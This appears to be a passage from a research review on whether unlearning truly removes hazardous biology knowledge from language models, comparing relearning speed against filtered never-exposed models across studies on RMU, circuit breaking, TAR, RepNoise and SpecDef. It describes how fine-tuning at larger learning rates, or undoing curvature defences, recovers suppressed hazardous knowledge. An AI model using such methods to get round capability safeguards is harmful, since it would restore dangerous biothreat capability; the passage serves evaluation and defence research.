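When training ends, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which should delete the biology along with them.

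Selective gradient masking is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. An article on a disease may be labelled as medicine but still explain a lot of biology, and a filter that removes only biology articles will let it through. With selective gradient masking, the reserved weights already specialise in biology, so they should absorb much of what an unlabelled passage teaches. Shilov and colleagues found evidence of this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where unlabelled Spanish text produced much stronger updates to the weights reserved for Spanish than English text did.

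Shilov and colleagues compared the method against two data filters. The weak filter removed articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one. They also applied RMU, a standard unlearning method, to the unfiltered model.

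They then fine-tuned all four models on equal parts biology and other text until each model's loss on held-out biology articles matched the unfiltered model's. Each training step used about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Savings of the RMU model in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 85% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 86% |
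| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | – |

The savings against the two filtered models come from

$$1 - \frac{13}{85} \approx 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \frac{13}{92} \approx 0.86.$$

The RMU model therefore needed only about a seventh as much biology text as a model that had never trained on biology articles. This is strong evidence that RMU left most of the head start in place, though it comes from one RMU model with one group of settings.

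The step counts are all multiples of 25, so the researchers may have checked the loss only every 25 steps. In that case, the RMU model reached the target between steps 25 and 50, and the weakly filtered model between steps 300 and 325. The savings could then be anywhere from 83% to 92%. The weakly and strictly filtered models differ by only one 25-step interval, so the true gap between them could be close to zero.

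Both filtered models caught up after training on fewer biology tokens than the roughly 137 million in the full training set. They had already learned English and facts about many things that biology articles mention, such as places and people, so they did not learn biology from nothing. A reference model should have this kind of knowledge, because the unlearned model has it too.

### Choosing between two never-exposed models

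The weakly filtered model was still exposed to some biology, because its training data covered diseases, proteins and ecosystems in articles under other headings. The strictly filtered model was exposed to much less, but its filter also removed chemistry and medicine that nobody meant to exclude.

Shilov and colleagues estimated how much the filters worsened performance in these neighbouring subjects. They trained a series of unfiltered models with different amounts of computation, then used them to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the weakly filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7% less computation. The strictly filtered model did only as well as one trained with 67% less.

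These errors should push the estimate of savings in opposite directions. Biology that gets past the weak filter helps the reference model learn, which makes the unlearned model's savings look smaller than they are. The strictly filtered model learns more slowly without the missing chemistry and medicine, which makes the savings look larger. If nothing else differs, the estimate from a perfect filter should fall between the two results.

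For RMU, the range is narrow, and the choice of reference hardly matters. It matters much more for a method that comes close to success. Compared with the strict filter, selective gradient masking has savings of zero, which suggests that it left no head start. Compared with the weak filter, its savings are

$$1 - \frac{92}{85} \approx -0.08,$$

so it relearned more slowly than a model that had never trained on biology articles. It may have absorbed biology that the weak filter missed. It may also just have been a slightly worse model, since its loss on general subjects was higher than that of either filtered model.

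Shilov and colleagues tested the second explanation, general weakness, by repeating the fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of both filtered models, which were slightly worse on general subjects than the finished masked model. The masked model now needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, and its biology loss stayed above that of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore can't account for most of the masked model's resistance, but it may account for the small advantage it had shown over the weakly filtered model.

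The loss curves in this matched comparison show an early difference that the step count misses. The masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, then followed almost the same path. Shilov and colleagues think the method may have removed some of the biology only superficially. A few easily recovered pieces of knowledge could produce this pattern, but so could an adjustment to the outputs after the researchers deleted part of the network. The final step count would be nearly the same under either explanation.

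Another experiment in the same paper, using models of 64 million parameters, suggests a better kind of reference. Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on the same English stories with increasing amounts of Spanish added. They could then convert any loss on Spanish into the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match it. One masked model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, or 0.7% as many.

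This comparison came before any fine-tuning, so it could not detect hidden knowledge of Spanish. But the same series could serve as a scale for relearning. A researcher could fine-tune every model in it and report, for example, that an unlearned model relearns as fast as one exposed to 10 million tokens. Evaluators would then no longer need a perfectly unexposed model.

### From broad subjects to specific facts

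Korean, multiplication and biology are broad, highly structured subjects. Someone who relearns a little Korean grammar can use it in every sentence, and a model probably benefits in a similar way. Hazardous knowledge may consist partly of separate details that appear in only a few documents. These may be harder to revive, like the pair of names that appeared only once in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A model could therefore show savings of 85% on biology in general but much higher or lower savings on a particular fact.

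Shilov and colleagues also used a broad measure, the average loss over all tokens in biology articles, and much of that loss depends on vocabulary, style and common knowledge. A model could return to its old average without recovering a rare fact, or it could recover the fact long before the average returned. They did check that selective gradient masking had raised the loss on many biology tokens, not just a few, but only in the model before fine-tuning.

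According to Shilov and colleagues, models of this size are also too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, which would be a more direct test. Lee and colleagues did use WMDP, but with a published model that had no version trained without the target data. Neither group could therefore compare an unlearned model with a never-exposed one on questions about hazardous subjects.

Scale could change the savings in either direction. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a large never-exposed model might catch up sooner, which would reduce the savings. A large unlearned model might also recover faster for the same reason, which would increase them. The target data's share of the training data matters too. Half of Lee and colleagues' language data was Korean, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that even their biology share of roughly 4% is probably higher than the share of hazardous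 material in real training data.

Small models could still help answer the question about specific facts. A researcher could mix invented facts into the pretraining data of one model and leave them out of another, repeating some facts once and others hundreds of times. After unlearning, the two models' relearning curves would show how the head start depends on repetition. Because the facts are invented, neither model could have learned them from other data. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays would be suitable, but Deeb and Roger added them by fine-tuning, which may store facts differently than pretraining does. Pretraining the models that Lee and colleagues used took two to three days on one to four processors, so the experiment would be practical.

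## A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained without biothreat text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models large enough to give meaningful scores on WMDP, and some of these models saw almost no text about biological threats. Researchers can therefore compare a safeguarded model with one that had almost no exposure to a hazardous subject, using questions about that subject. No larger set of matched models of this kind appears to be public.

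### How the models differ

Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more with a higher share of scientific papers and question-and-answer examples. The baseline model trained on unfiltered data. To build the filters, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The filters flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms.

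The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the web text and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. The weak filter removed the same web text, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep, and removed only 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Training each model took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors.

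To make the safeguarded models, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the baseline. They also made a version with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand changes to its activations chosen to bring out the unwanted knowledge. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered and circuit-broken models did about equally well at not answering the hazardous questions. Filtering did not clearly reduce general ability. The average score on four general benchmarks was 56.1% for the baseline, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

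### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the biology forget set for two passes, or 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. They did this four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice training low-rank adapters, and plotted the average. The longest run in the ten earlier studies they list was 3,000 steps.

The filtered models resisted for the whole run and were the most resistant of all the models, whichever of two question formats the test used. O'Brien and colleagues put their advantage over circuit breaking at more than an order of magnitude, which implies that the circuit-broken models held out for fewer than 1,000 steps. If both figures refer to the same score, the savings of the circuit-broken models are

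$$S = 1 - \frac{N_u}{N_0} > 1 - \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} = 90\%.$$

This is only a rough estimate, because O'Brien and colleagues present recovery as curves and do not set a threshold score.

The forget set includes papers that Li and colleagues used to write the test questions, so the filtered models were trained on many of the answers twice. They still resisted, which suggests that a model of this size learns to answer WMDP questions slowly from papers. The circuit-broken models could hardly have learned the same material from the same papers in a tenth of the time or less, so most of what they regained must have been in their weights already.

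Circuit breaking itself does not seem to make a model quick to learn. O'Brien and colleagues also applied it to the filtered models, which then resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models without it, and perhaps slightly better. The fast recovery therefore depends on the hazardous text in the baseline's pretraining.

The fine-tuning runs were less thorough in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate, whereas Deeb and Roger searched for the rate that recovered the most knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also averaged the results of full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, although an attacker would use whichever worked better. A stronger attack might have overcome the filtered models' resistance sooner, which would make the savings smaller.

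*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studied smaller models and avoided the problem of the single learning rate by choosing the best rate for each model. It measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered baseline. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtered models needed up to ten times as much fine-tuning as models unlearned with RMU, so RMU's savings were up to 90%. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as the models grew, which is some evidence that larger unlearned models have a larger head start, at least up to that size. The result for circuit breaking at 6.9 billion parameters is consistent with this, but the two studies used different methods and measures.

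Even 10,000 steps is not much protection in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good fine-tuning data may be harder to obtain than computing power, since even WMDP's proxy data was expensive to produce. It is unknown how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

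### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles from WikiText instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change.

The circuit-broken models' recovery after training on WikiText is the clearest evidence in the study that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The filtered models learned nothing from WikiText that helped on the test, so the circuit-broken models are very unlikely to have learned the knowledge from it. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained image classifiers on retained pictures. The circuit-broken models had lost little general ability, unlike the collapsed model that Xu and colleagues restored with unrelated text, so regaining general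 ability cannot explain their recovery.

A developer could run the WikiText test without handling any hazardous material, and a failure would be informative even without a matching model trained on filtered data for comparison. A pass would be much less informative, because some methods in earlier experiments withstood training on unrelated text for longer than training on text from the forget set.

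### Guessing the answer without the question

The scores in these experiments depend on how the test questions are written. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, nearly twice the chance rate. When they showed three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it had probably not memorised the benchmark.

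All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing them. If they had been guessing at random and independently, this would have happened on about 20 of the 1,273 questions:

$$1{,}273 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 \approx 20.$$

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset. This subset is better than the full benchmark but still partly guessable. Llama 3.3's 54.7% is 696 correct answers. Of these, 291 are in the robust subset, so the model got 34% of that subset right without reading the questions. The same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two models.

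Their other remedy was a cloze (fill-in) test, in which the model never sees the four options side by side. The evaluation software gives the model the question $q$ and calculates how probable the model finds each answer $a$ on its own, adjusted for length:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\log p(a \mid q)}{\text{length}(a)}.$$

The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. Because the model doesn't see the options together, it can't pick the longest or rule out the odd one. This version has 1,076 questions. It leaves out 197 that make no sense without their options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

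The table shows accuracy before any fine-tuning. Chance is 25% in every column.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust subset | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

On the full benchmark, the strongly filtered model has

$$\frac{39.9 - 25}{52.8 - 25} \approx 54\%$$

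of the baseline's advantage over chance, although it trained on almost none of the relevant text. The figure is about the same on the robust subset. On the cloze version the advantage disappears. The filtered model's score on the full benchmark therefore probably reflects clever guessing and harmless biology more than leaks in the filter.

The cloze version's own weakness is its difficulty. The baseline scores only 11 points above chance, and the sampling error on 1,076 questions is about three points either way, so it is hard to tell a partial recovery from a full one. Stronger models also score much lower on it than on the full benchmark, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, falling from 72.4% to 46.3%. Some of that drop must come from facts that a model can recognise in a list but assigns low probability to in the answer's exact wording.

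*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that models with equal multiple-choice scores could differ significantly when they had to write their answers.

### What a rising score means

Researchers usually treat 25% as the score of a model with no hazardous knowledge. For a model like O'Brien and colleagues' baseline, the right figure is about 40%. If an unlearned version scored 25%, it would be doing much worse than a model never trained on the hazardous text. Golatkar and colleagues described this kind of overshoot. Fine-tuning could then raise the unlearned version's score by 15 points just by restoring its ability to guess and its knowledge of ordinary biology.

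In an earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues, background text raised a model's accuracy on WMDP from 24.67% to 47.79%. If a version of that model trained without biothreat text would also have scored 40%, about two thirds of the 23-point rise could have occurred without the model relearning any hazardous facts. No such version exists, so the true figure is unknown.

Scores rose for the wrong reasons in two of O'Brien and colleagues' other experiments. In one, they optimised a disturbance to the models' activations until the models answered 32 practice questions correctly, then tested them on other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but failed in the cloze format. A single disturbance tuned on 32 questions could hardly supply the answers to hundreds of others, and the researchers suspect that it made the models better at exploiting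 the multiple-choice format.

In the other experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the final stage of a filtered model's training. They hoped this would make the real facts harder to learn, but it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They speculate that text that resembled real biology, even with false content, was enough to help the models pick out plausible answers.

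They also checked whether the filtered models did badly because they had less practice with multiple-choice tests. Training on nearly 99,000 practice documents from other subjects raised the robust score by 2.1 points for the baseline and 2.0 points for the weakly filtered model. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains almost none of the gap between the two models.

The finding about circuit breaking stands despite this problem. The filtered models could use the same shortcuts and were trained on the same papers, yet they recovered far more slowly. The result also held on the cloze version. The problem is more serious for studies that lack a model never exposed to the hazardous text and report only a multiple-choice score before and after fine-tuning.

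### Gaps in the comparison

The filtered models are imperfect references. The list of terms caught 98% of the labelled documents about the hazardous subjects, but most of the labelled documents were scientific papers or rewrites of them. The filter may do worse on the lecture notes and forum posts found on the web.

The filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. Between 42% and 56% of the labelled documents it flagged were not about the hazardous subjects. As in Shilov and colleagues' study, hazardous text that the filter missed should lower the estimate of savings, and the loss of harmless biology should raise it. Shilov and colleagues could gauge these effects by comparing a narrow filter with a broad one, but O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters treated the first 500 billion tokens identically. A model that O'Brien and colleagues also released would make a better contrast, because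 its much lighter filter removed 0.94% of the web documents.

The study covers one subject and one model size, using models without chat training. It also tests a narrow range of safeguards. Circuit breaking and its variant both scramble activations, so the results may not carry over to gradient difference, distillation or the newer methods that resist retraining on related facts. The *deep ignorance unfiltered* download page from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the project, offers 18 models for work on unlearning and other topics. These include many intermediate checkpoints, which researchers could use to match models on general ability, as Shilov and colleagues did. Searches found no later study that uses these models to test other unlearning methods.

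Relearning speed also measures only what the weights contain, and an attacker can put facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts this way, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful abstract. The risk may be limited, since anyone who can find the right document can also read it.

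### A filtered genome model that learned quickly

Filtering has not always made a subject slow to learn. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts genetic sequences instead of words, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Its developers had left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the missing groups and measured its perplexity on others. Perplexity is lower when a model is better at predicting the next item in a sequence.

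When the model trained on species closely related to the test species, its perplexity fell within 50 steps to its level on harmless sequences from its original training data. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. In one test on a held-out genus, the next group up from a species, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

The quick recovery is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' results. Closely related species have similar genomes, so a model that trains on some of them learns a good deal about the rest. In Deeb and Roger's terms, the training and test facts were not independent. The answers to WMDP questions have much less in common. Perplexity is also easier to improve than accuracy on questions, since a model can lower it by learning general patterns.

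Fast learning by the reference model also makes savings hard to measure, as it did in Chundawat and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a never-exposed model reaches the target in 50 steps and an unlearned one in 25. The savings are 50%, but ordinary variation between runs could produce a 25-step difference. If the never-exposed model needed 10,000 steps and the unlearned one still needed 25, the savings would be 99.75%. An evaluator who saw only the unlearned model's 25 steps could not tell these cases apart. Even a perfect unlearning method would offer little protection in the fast case, because an attacker could teach the model the subject from scratch in about 50 steps.

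Wei and colleagues also found that the model already had some relevant information before fine-tuning. They tested how well it could predict the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins, using a correlation that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect ranking. The correlation based on the model's output probabilities rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. But a linear probe trained on the original model's activations had already reached 0.159 on most of the same data, and fine-tuning barely improved the probe's result.

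Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to express information it had inferred from other organisms' genomes. If so, even a model never trained on the hazardous data can have hidden knowledge, and fast recovery alone does not show that a model was once trained on that data. Wei and colleagues stress that correlations this low are of little practical use. They also had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 and compared the filtered model with ESM 2, a protein-sequence model with a different design, so their results cannot provide a savings figure.

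### A developer's test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran on a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing its weights. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, assuming that an attacker might spend millions of dollars on computing.

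The resulting model scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on every biology test but one, where it scored one point higher. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before this training. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The test was designed to measure how capable an attacker could make the model, not relearning speed. Wallace and colleagues did not compare the number of steps with what an otherwise identical model would need if it had never seen the hazardous text. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret because the model could use the browser to look up facts instead of recovering them. Their fine-tuning data included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so those questions can't be used to test the model afterwards.

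Wallace and colleagues did make one comparison that resembles a matched pair, between gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini. The two models perform about equally well on general benchmarks, but OpenAI had not cut back o4-mini's biology data in the same way. After the same training to stop them refusing, they also scored about equally on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut had no substantial effect, and suggest that an attacker might gain little from adding the biology data back. However, the two models differ in other ways, and OpenAI only halved gpt-oss's biology data, which is very different from removing it.

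This is the closest thing to a relearning test by a frontier developer found so far, though developers may have published others with their 2026 releases. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

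## When speed misleads

How fast a model relearns depends on both what it still knows and how easy it is to train. A developer can make a model very hard to fine-tune without removing any of its knowledge. A model can also improve quickly on a test of hazardous knowledge while recovering little of that knowledge. Experiments have produced both results, so an evaluator has to rule them out before using relearning speed to measure the knowledge left after unlearning.

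### Defences that slow fine-tuning

Several methods try to make fine-tuning less effective. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model until its activations on harmful text look like random noise, so that they hold little information later fine-tuning could use. Tamper-resistant training (TAR) repeatedly fine-tunes copies of the model on hazardous data, then adjusts the model's weights so that future copies will still perform badly after the same fine-tuning. Other methods use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to flatten the loss around the model's weights after unlearning, so that small changes to the weights do little to bring back the answers.

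Each of these methods can slow relearning without erasing the facts. Ordinary gradient descent takes short steps on a flat part of the loss surface, because step length depends on the slope. It could therefore take a long time to reach weights that express the facts, even if they are close by. A larger learning rate lengthens the steps and may reach those weights quickly.

Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise with an unusually wide search for training settings and recovered as much from the RepNoise model as from the original. An evaluator who had tried only a few common settings could have mistaken a model that was hard to train for one that lacked the facts.

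### The same models at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which included RepNoise, an earlier method of Rosati's. They took models that other groups had unlearned and released, fine-tuned each on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, and tested it on 255 others. They counted the fine-tuning steps each model needed to score 60%, stopping at 510 steps, and repeated this at five learning rates, the largest 30 times the smallest.

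The table shows averages over three runs for some of the models, all versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. ELM and NPO are two more unlearning methods. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, trains a model to treat the forget text as an answer to avoid.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Steps to 60% at the smallest learning rate | Steps to 60% at the best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
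| Original, no unlearning | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8% after 510) | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8%) | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6%) | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | Not reached (45.6%) | 43 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | Not reached (44.4%) | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 66 |

At the smallest learning rate, 510 steps raise TAR's score by less than two points, which looks like near-perfect removal. At a rate ten times higher, the same model reaches 60% in 66 steps, or about 400 questions. TAR is still the slowest model in the table to recover, but an attacker would need very little extra effort to overcome the delay. Flattening the loss with SAM makes almost no difference at the best rate, where NPO takes 43 steps with it and 40 without.

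Rosati and colleagues conclude that some of these methods slowed recovery only at small learning rates, and that none prevented it once the researchers had tried enough rates. The methods' ranking also depends on the rate. At the second-smallest rate, recovery took 223 steps on average after gradient difference and 126 after TAR, but at the largest rate it took 50 and 66. The average of 223 is misleading because the reported spread fits two runs of about 80 steps and one that never reached 60%.

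Relearning speed also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, even when the model and its knowledge are the same. With AdamW, which was used for the table, the ELM model needed 20 steps at its best rate. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the same model needed 316 steps at the best of three rates and did not reach 60% within 765 steps at the other two.

### Slow training with the knowledge intact

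Rosati and colleagues explain these delays with standard results about optimisation. For one of the best methods that use only the slope of the loss, on a bowl-shaped surface, the number of steps $k$ that guarantees a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

Here $\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|$ is the distance between the starting weights and the target weights, and $L$ is a limit on how sharply the loss surface curves. A high $L$ forces the optimiser to take small steps, because longer ones would overshoot. If $L$ rises by a factor of 10,000, the guaranteed number of steps rises by a factor of about 100, even though the target is no further away.

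A developer who wants to slow fine-tuning could therefore try to increase the distance, but Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising. Pretrained weights already lie close to weights that suit most tasks, and gradient ascent has not moved models far enough away to protect them. Another option is to leave the model in a dip in the loss surface where training would get stuck, but such dips are rare and hard to find, and random noise in training can move the model out of them. Flattening the surface doesn't help much, because a flatter surface allows a higher learning rate. The remaining option is to make the surface steeper.

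They built a method, SpecDef, that does this without changing what the model computes. For example, a hypothetical model that multiplies its input by 2 would give the same outputs if it multiplied by 2,000 and then by 0.001. Adding 0.001 to the original 2 would barely change the outputs, but adding it to the second number in the new version would double them. SpecDef similarly stretches a few of the model's weight matrices, inserting an extra layer for each one to cancel the stretch. The model's score on MMLU, the general exam, changed by at most 0.6 points.

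Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the ELM model's score from 20.4% to above 60% at all five learning rates. With a strong enough version of SpecDef, every run broke down within about 10 steps, and the scores stayed near 20%. SpecDef barely changes the model's answers, and none of its steps removes information about biology. Yet judged by relearning speed, the model seems to have kept the knowledge without SpecDef and lost it with SpecDef.

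SpecDef also blocked fine-tuning on a Llama model that had not been unlearned and already answered about half of the test questions correctly. Evaluators would see from that model's benchmark score that it had the knowledge. The ELM version is more worrying for evaluators because it scores low before fine-tuning and does not recover afterwards, so it passes both tests.

Breakdown here means that the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity at least doubling. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence because an attacker wants a model that works. As a test of what the model knows, though, a run that destroys it is closer to a failed measurement than to a low score. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore fast training with an amount of computation that grows only in proportion to the model's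 size. When they did this to a defended model, it reached 60% again in 30 to 130 steps, so the knowledge had still been recoverable.

SpecDef makes the model hard to train on any subject, which its inventors list as a limitation. This limitation also makes the defence easy to detect, because an evaluator can try to teach the model something harmless. If that fails too, the model's slow relearning is weak evidence about how much hazardous knowledge is left.

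### When resisting relearning is the goal

Some researchers now design unlearning methods to score well on relearning tests. Tran and Woo designed theirs to maximise relearning convergence delay, the area between a model's error as it relearns and the lowest error it could reach. They argue from transfer learning, where a model that has already trained on relevant data usually learns a related task faster than a new model, even if both start with similar scores. Speed can therefore reveal knowledge that scores miss. They also point out that earlier studies recorded relearning time in seconds, which doesn't show how to improve a method. Their measure can help with this because its upper limit depends on quantities that a method can change.

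Each step of their method trains the model on the retain set and trains it in reverse on the forget set. It also shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,N - \eta \nabla_r + c\,\eta \nabla_f.$$

Here $N$ is fresh noise, $\nabla_r$ and $\nabla_f$ are the gradients on the retain and forget sets, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c$ sets the strength of the reverse training. If $\alpha$ were 0.999, a thousand steps would shrink the direct contribution of the original weights to about 37%, while training on the retain set would rebuild what the model needed. At its strongest setting, Lee and colleagues' UNDO, which also damages and repairs the weights, matched a model never exposed to the forget data. So there is some reason to expect Tran and Woo's method to remove information, regardless of its score for delay.

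The score itself is weaker evidence, because a method could achieve a long delay just by making the loss surface harder to descend. Tran and Woo's upper limit on the delay depends partly on the condition number, which measures how uneven the curvature is, and they interpret a high condition number as meaning that the forgotten information is difficult to relearn. But SpecDef shows that a developer can change curvature enormously while leaving the knowledge in place. A comparison with a model that was never exposed to the knowledge would reveal a delay too long for missing facts to explain.

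Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to existing defences in *Not All Change Is Damage*, arguing that low relearning alone cannot distinguish a model that resists recovering the forgotten facts from one that has lost its ability to learn. TAR's training tests useful abilities, but only before the simulated attack. A model that hardly responds to any fine-tuning could pass that test and also show very little relearning.

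Their alternative, update-matched unlearning, starts with a model that another method has already unlearned. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy on the forgotten answers and records how the weights change. It then adds the same change to the model it is defending and to a reference, which is a frozen copy of the unlearned model. Training pushes the defended model to keep failing on the forget set while matching the reference on the retain set. Because both models have received the same change, training doesn't penalise the defended model for ordinary learning. The final choice among saved versions depends partly on how well each learns new tasks.

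In tests on TOFU and another benchmark, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set recovered about 30 percentage points less after this treatment than after ordinary unlearning. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points on average. When the researchers compared the defended model with a reference that had not received the change, relearning stayed about as low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of the ordinary unlearned model. The two versions would have similar relearning curves, although one had become worse at learning in general.

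Accuracy on new tasks shows that the model can still learn, but it does not show that the facts are gone. The training objective rewards the model for failing on the forget set after a simulated attack, and the model could do this by resisting that kind of attack while keeping the facts. TAR also trained against simulated attacks, and its protection failed at larger learning rates. TOFU may also be an easier test than removing pretrained knowledge, because its facts come from fine-tuning. The best test of such a method is a kind of fine-tuning not used in its training.

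A developer may reasonably want resistance to relearning for its own sake, since a longer delay means more work for an attacker. Tran and Woo are right to try to increase it for that purpose. But if a method trains for slow relearning, slow relearning is no longer independent evidence that the method removed the knowledge.

### Learning the test

The learning-rate experiments also show how a score can rise without any forgotten knowledge returning. The original Llama model had not unlearned anything, yet its score rose from 48.2% to 60.9% in 10 steps at the largest learning rate. Those steps covered only 60 questions, which could hardly have taught it enough biology to answer an extra eighth of the questions on a separate test. It probably learned to apply what it already knew to the question format, and to use shortcuts such as favouring the longest option.

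Rosati and colleagues also tested O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model, which had seen almost no text about biological threats. Its score rose from 40.8% to 61.8% after 126 steps at the largest learning rate, passing the 52.8% that O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered baseline had scored before any fine-tuning. The filtered models had resisted about 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, so training on the benchmark's own questions was far more effective than training on the papers behind them. Shortcuts and WMDP's near-duplicate questions could explain some of this.

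If the evaluators had seen only an unlearned model rise from 41% to 62% in 126 steps, they might have concluded that it had kept a lot of hazardous knowledge. The filtered model shows how much of such a rise could come from the fine-tuning. It also suggests that the faster models had a head start, since RMU took 23 steps at its best rate and the filtered model took 126, which gives savings of 82%.

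The figure for TAR depends heavily on the learning rate. With the best rate for each model, TAR's savings are

$$1 - \frac{66}{126} \approx 48\%.$$

At the second-largest rate, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while TAR again needed 66 steps. An evaluator who used that rate for both would report savings of more than 87%. Neither figure is a precise estimate, because the filtered model differs in design from Llama and its reported results cover only two of the five rates.

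Using test questions whose answers can't be inferred from the fine-tuning data, such as questions about Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, would do much to prevent scores from rising through practice.

### Repairing a damaged model

Unlearning sometimes ruins a model, and fine-tuning may then improve its answers on every subject. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to four models, then fine-tuned most of the results on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set for five passes. Their framework, TRIAGE, estimates how much each method changed the way the model's loss depends on its weights, with separate estimates for the forget text, neighbouring subjects and ordinary text. A method counts as globally destructive if its effect on ordinary text is at least three quarters of the larger of its other two effects.

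Gradient ascent was destructive in this sense on Zephyr-7B, reducing the model's general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%, about chance. Fine-tuning then raised its average score on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions from 24.5% to 41.0%. A model that cannot answer exam questions on any subject has to regain some general ability before any hazardous knowledge can show up in its score, so at least part of this rise was probably recovered general ability. Most of the rise could be, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also scored around 40% on the biology questions. The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a different model and its average includes cybersecurity.

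Damage does not always lead to a rise like this. Gradient difference left Zephyr with the same scores on the hazardous questions and a general accuracy of 25.6%, but the same fine-tuning raised its average by only 0.3 points. Nobody could have predicted from the benchmark scores that one model would improve so much more than the other.

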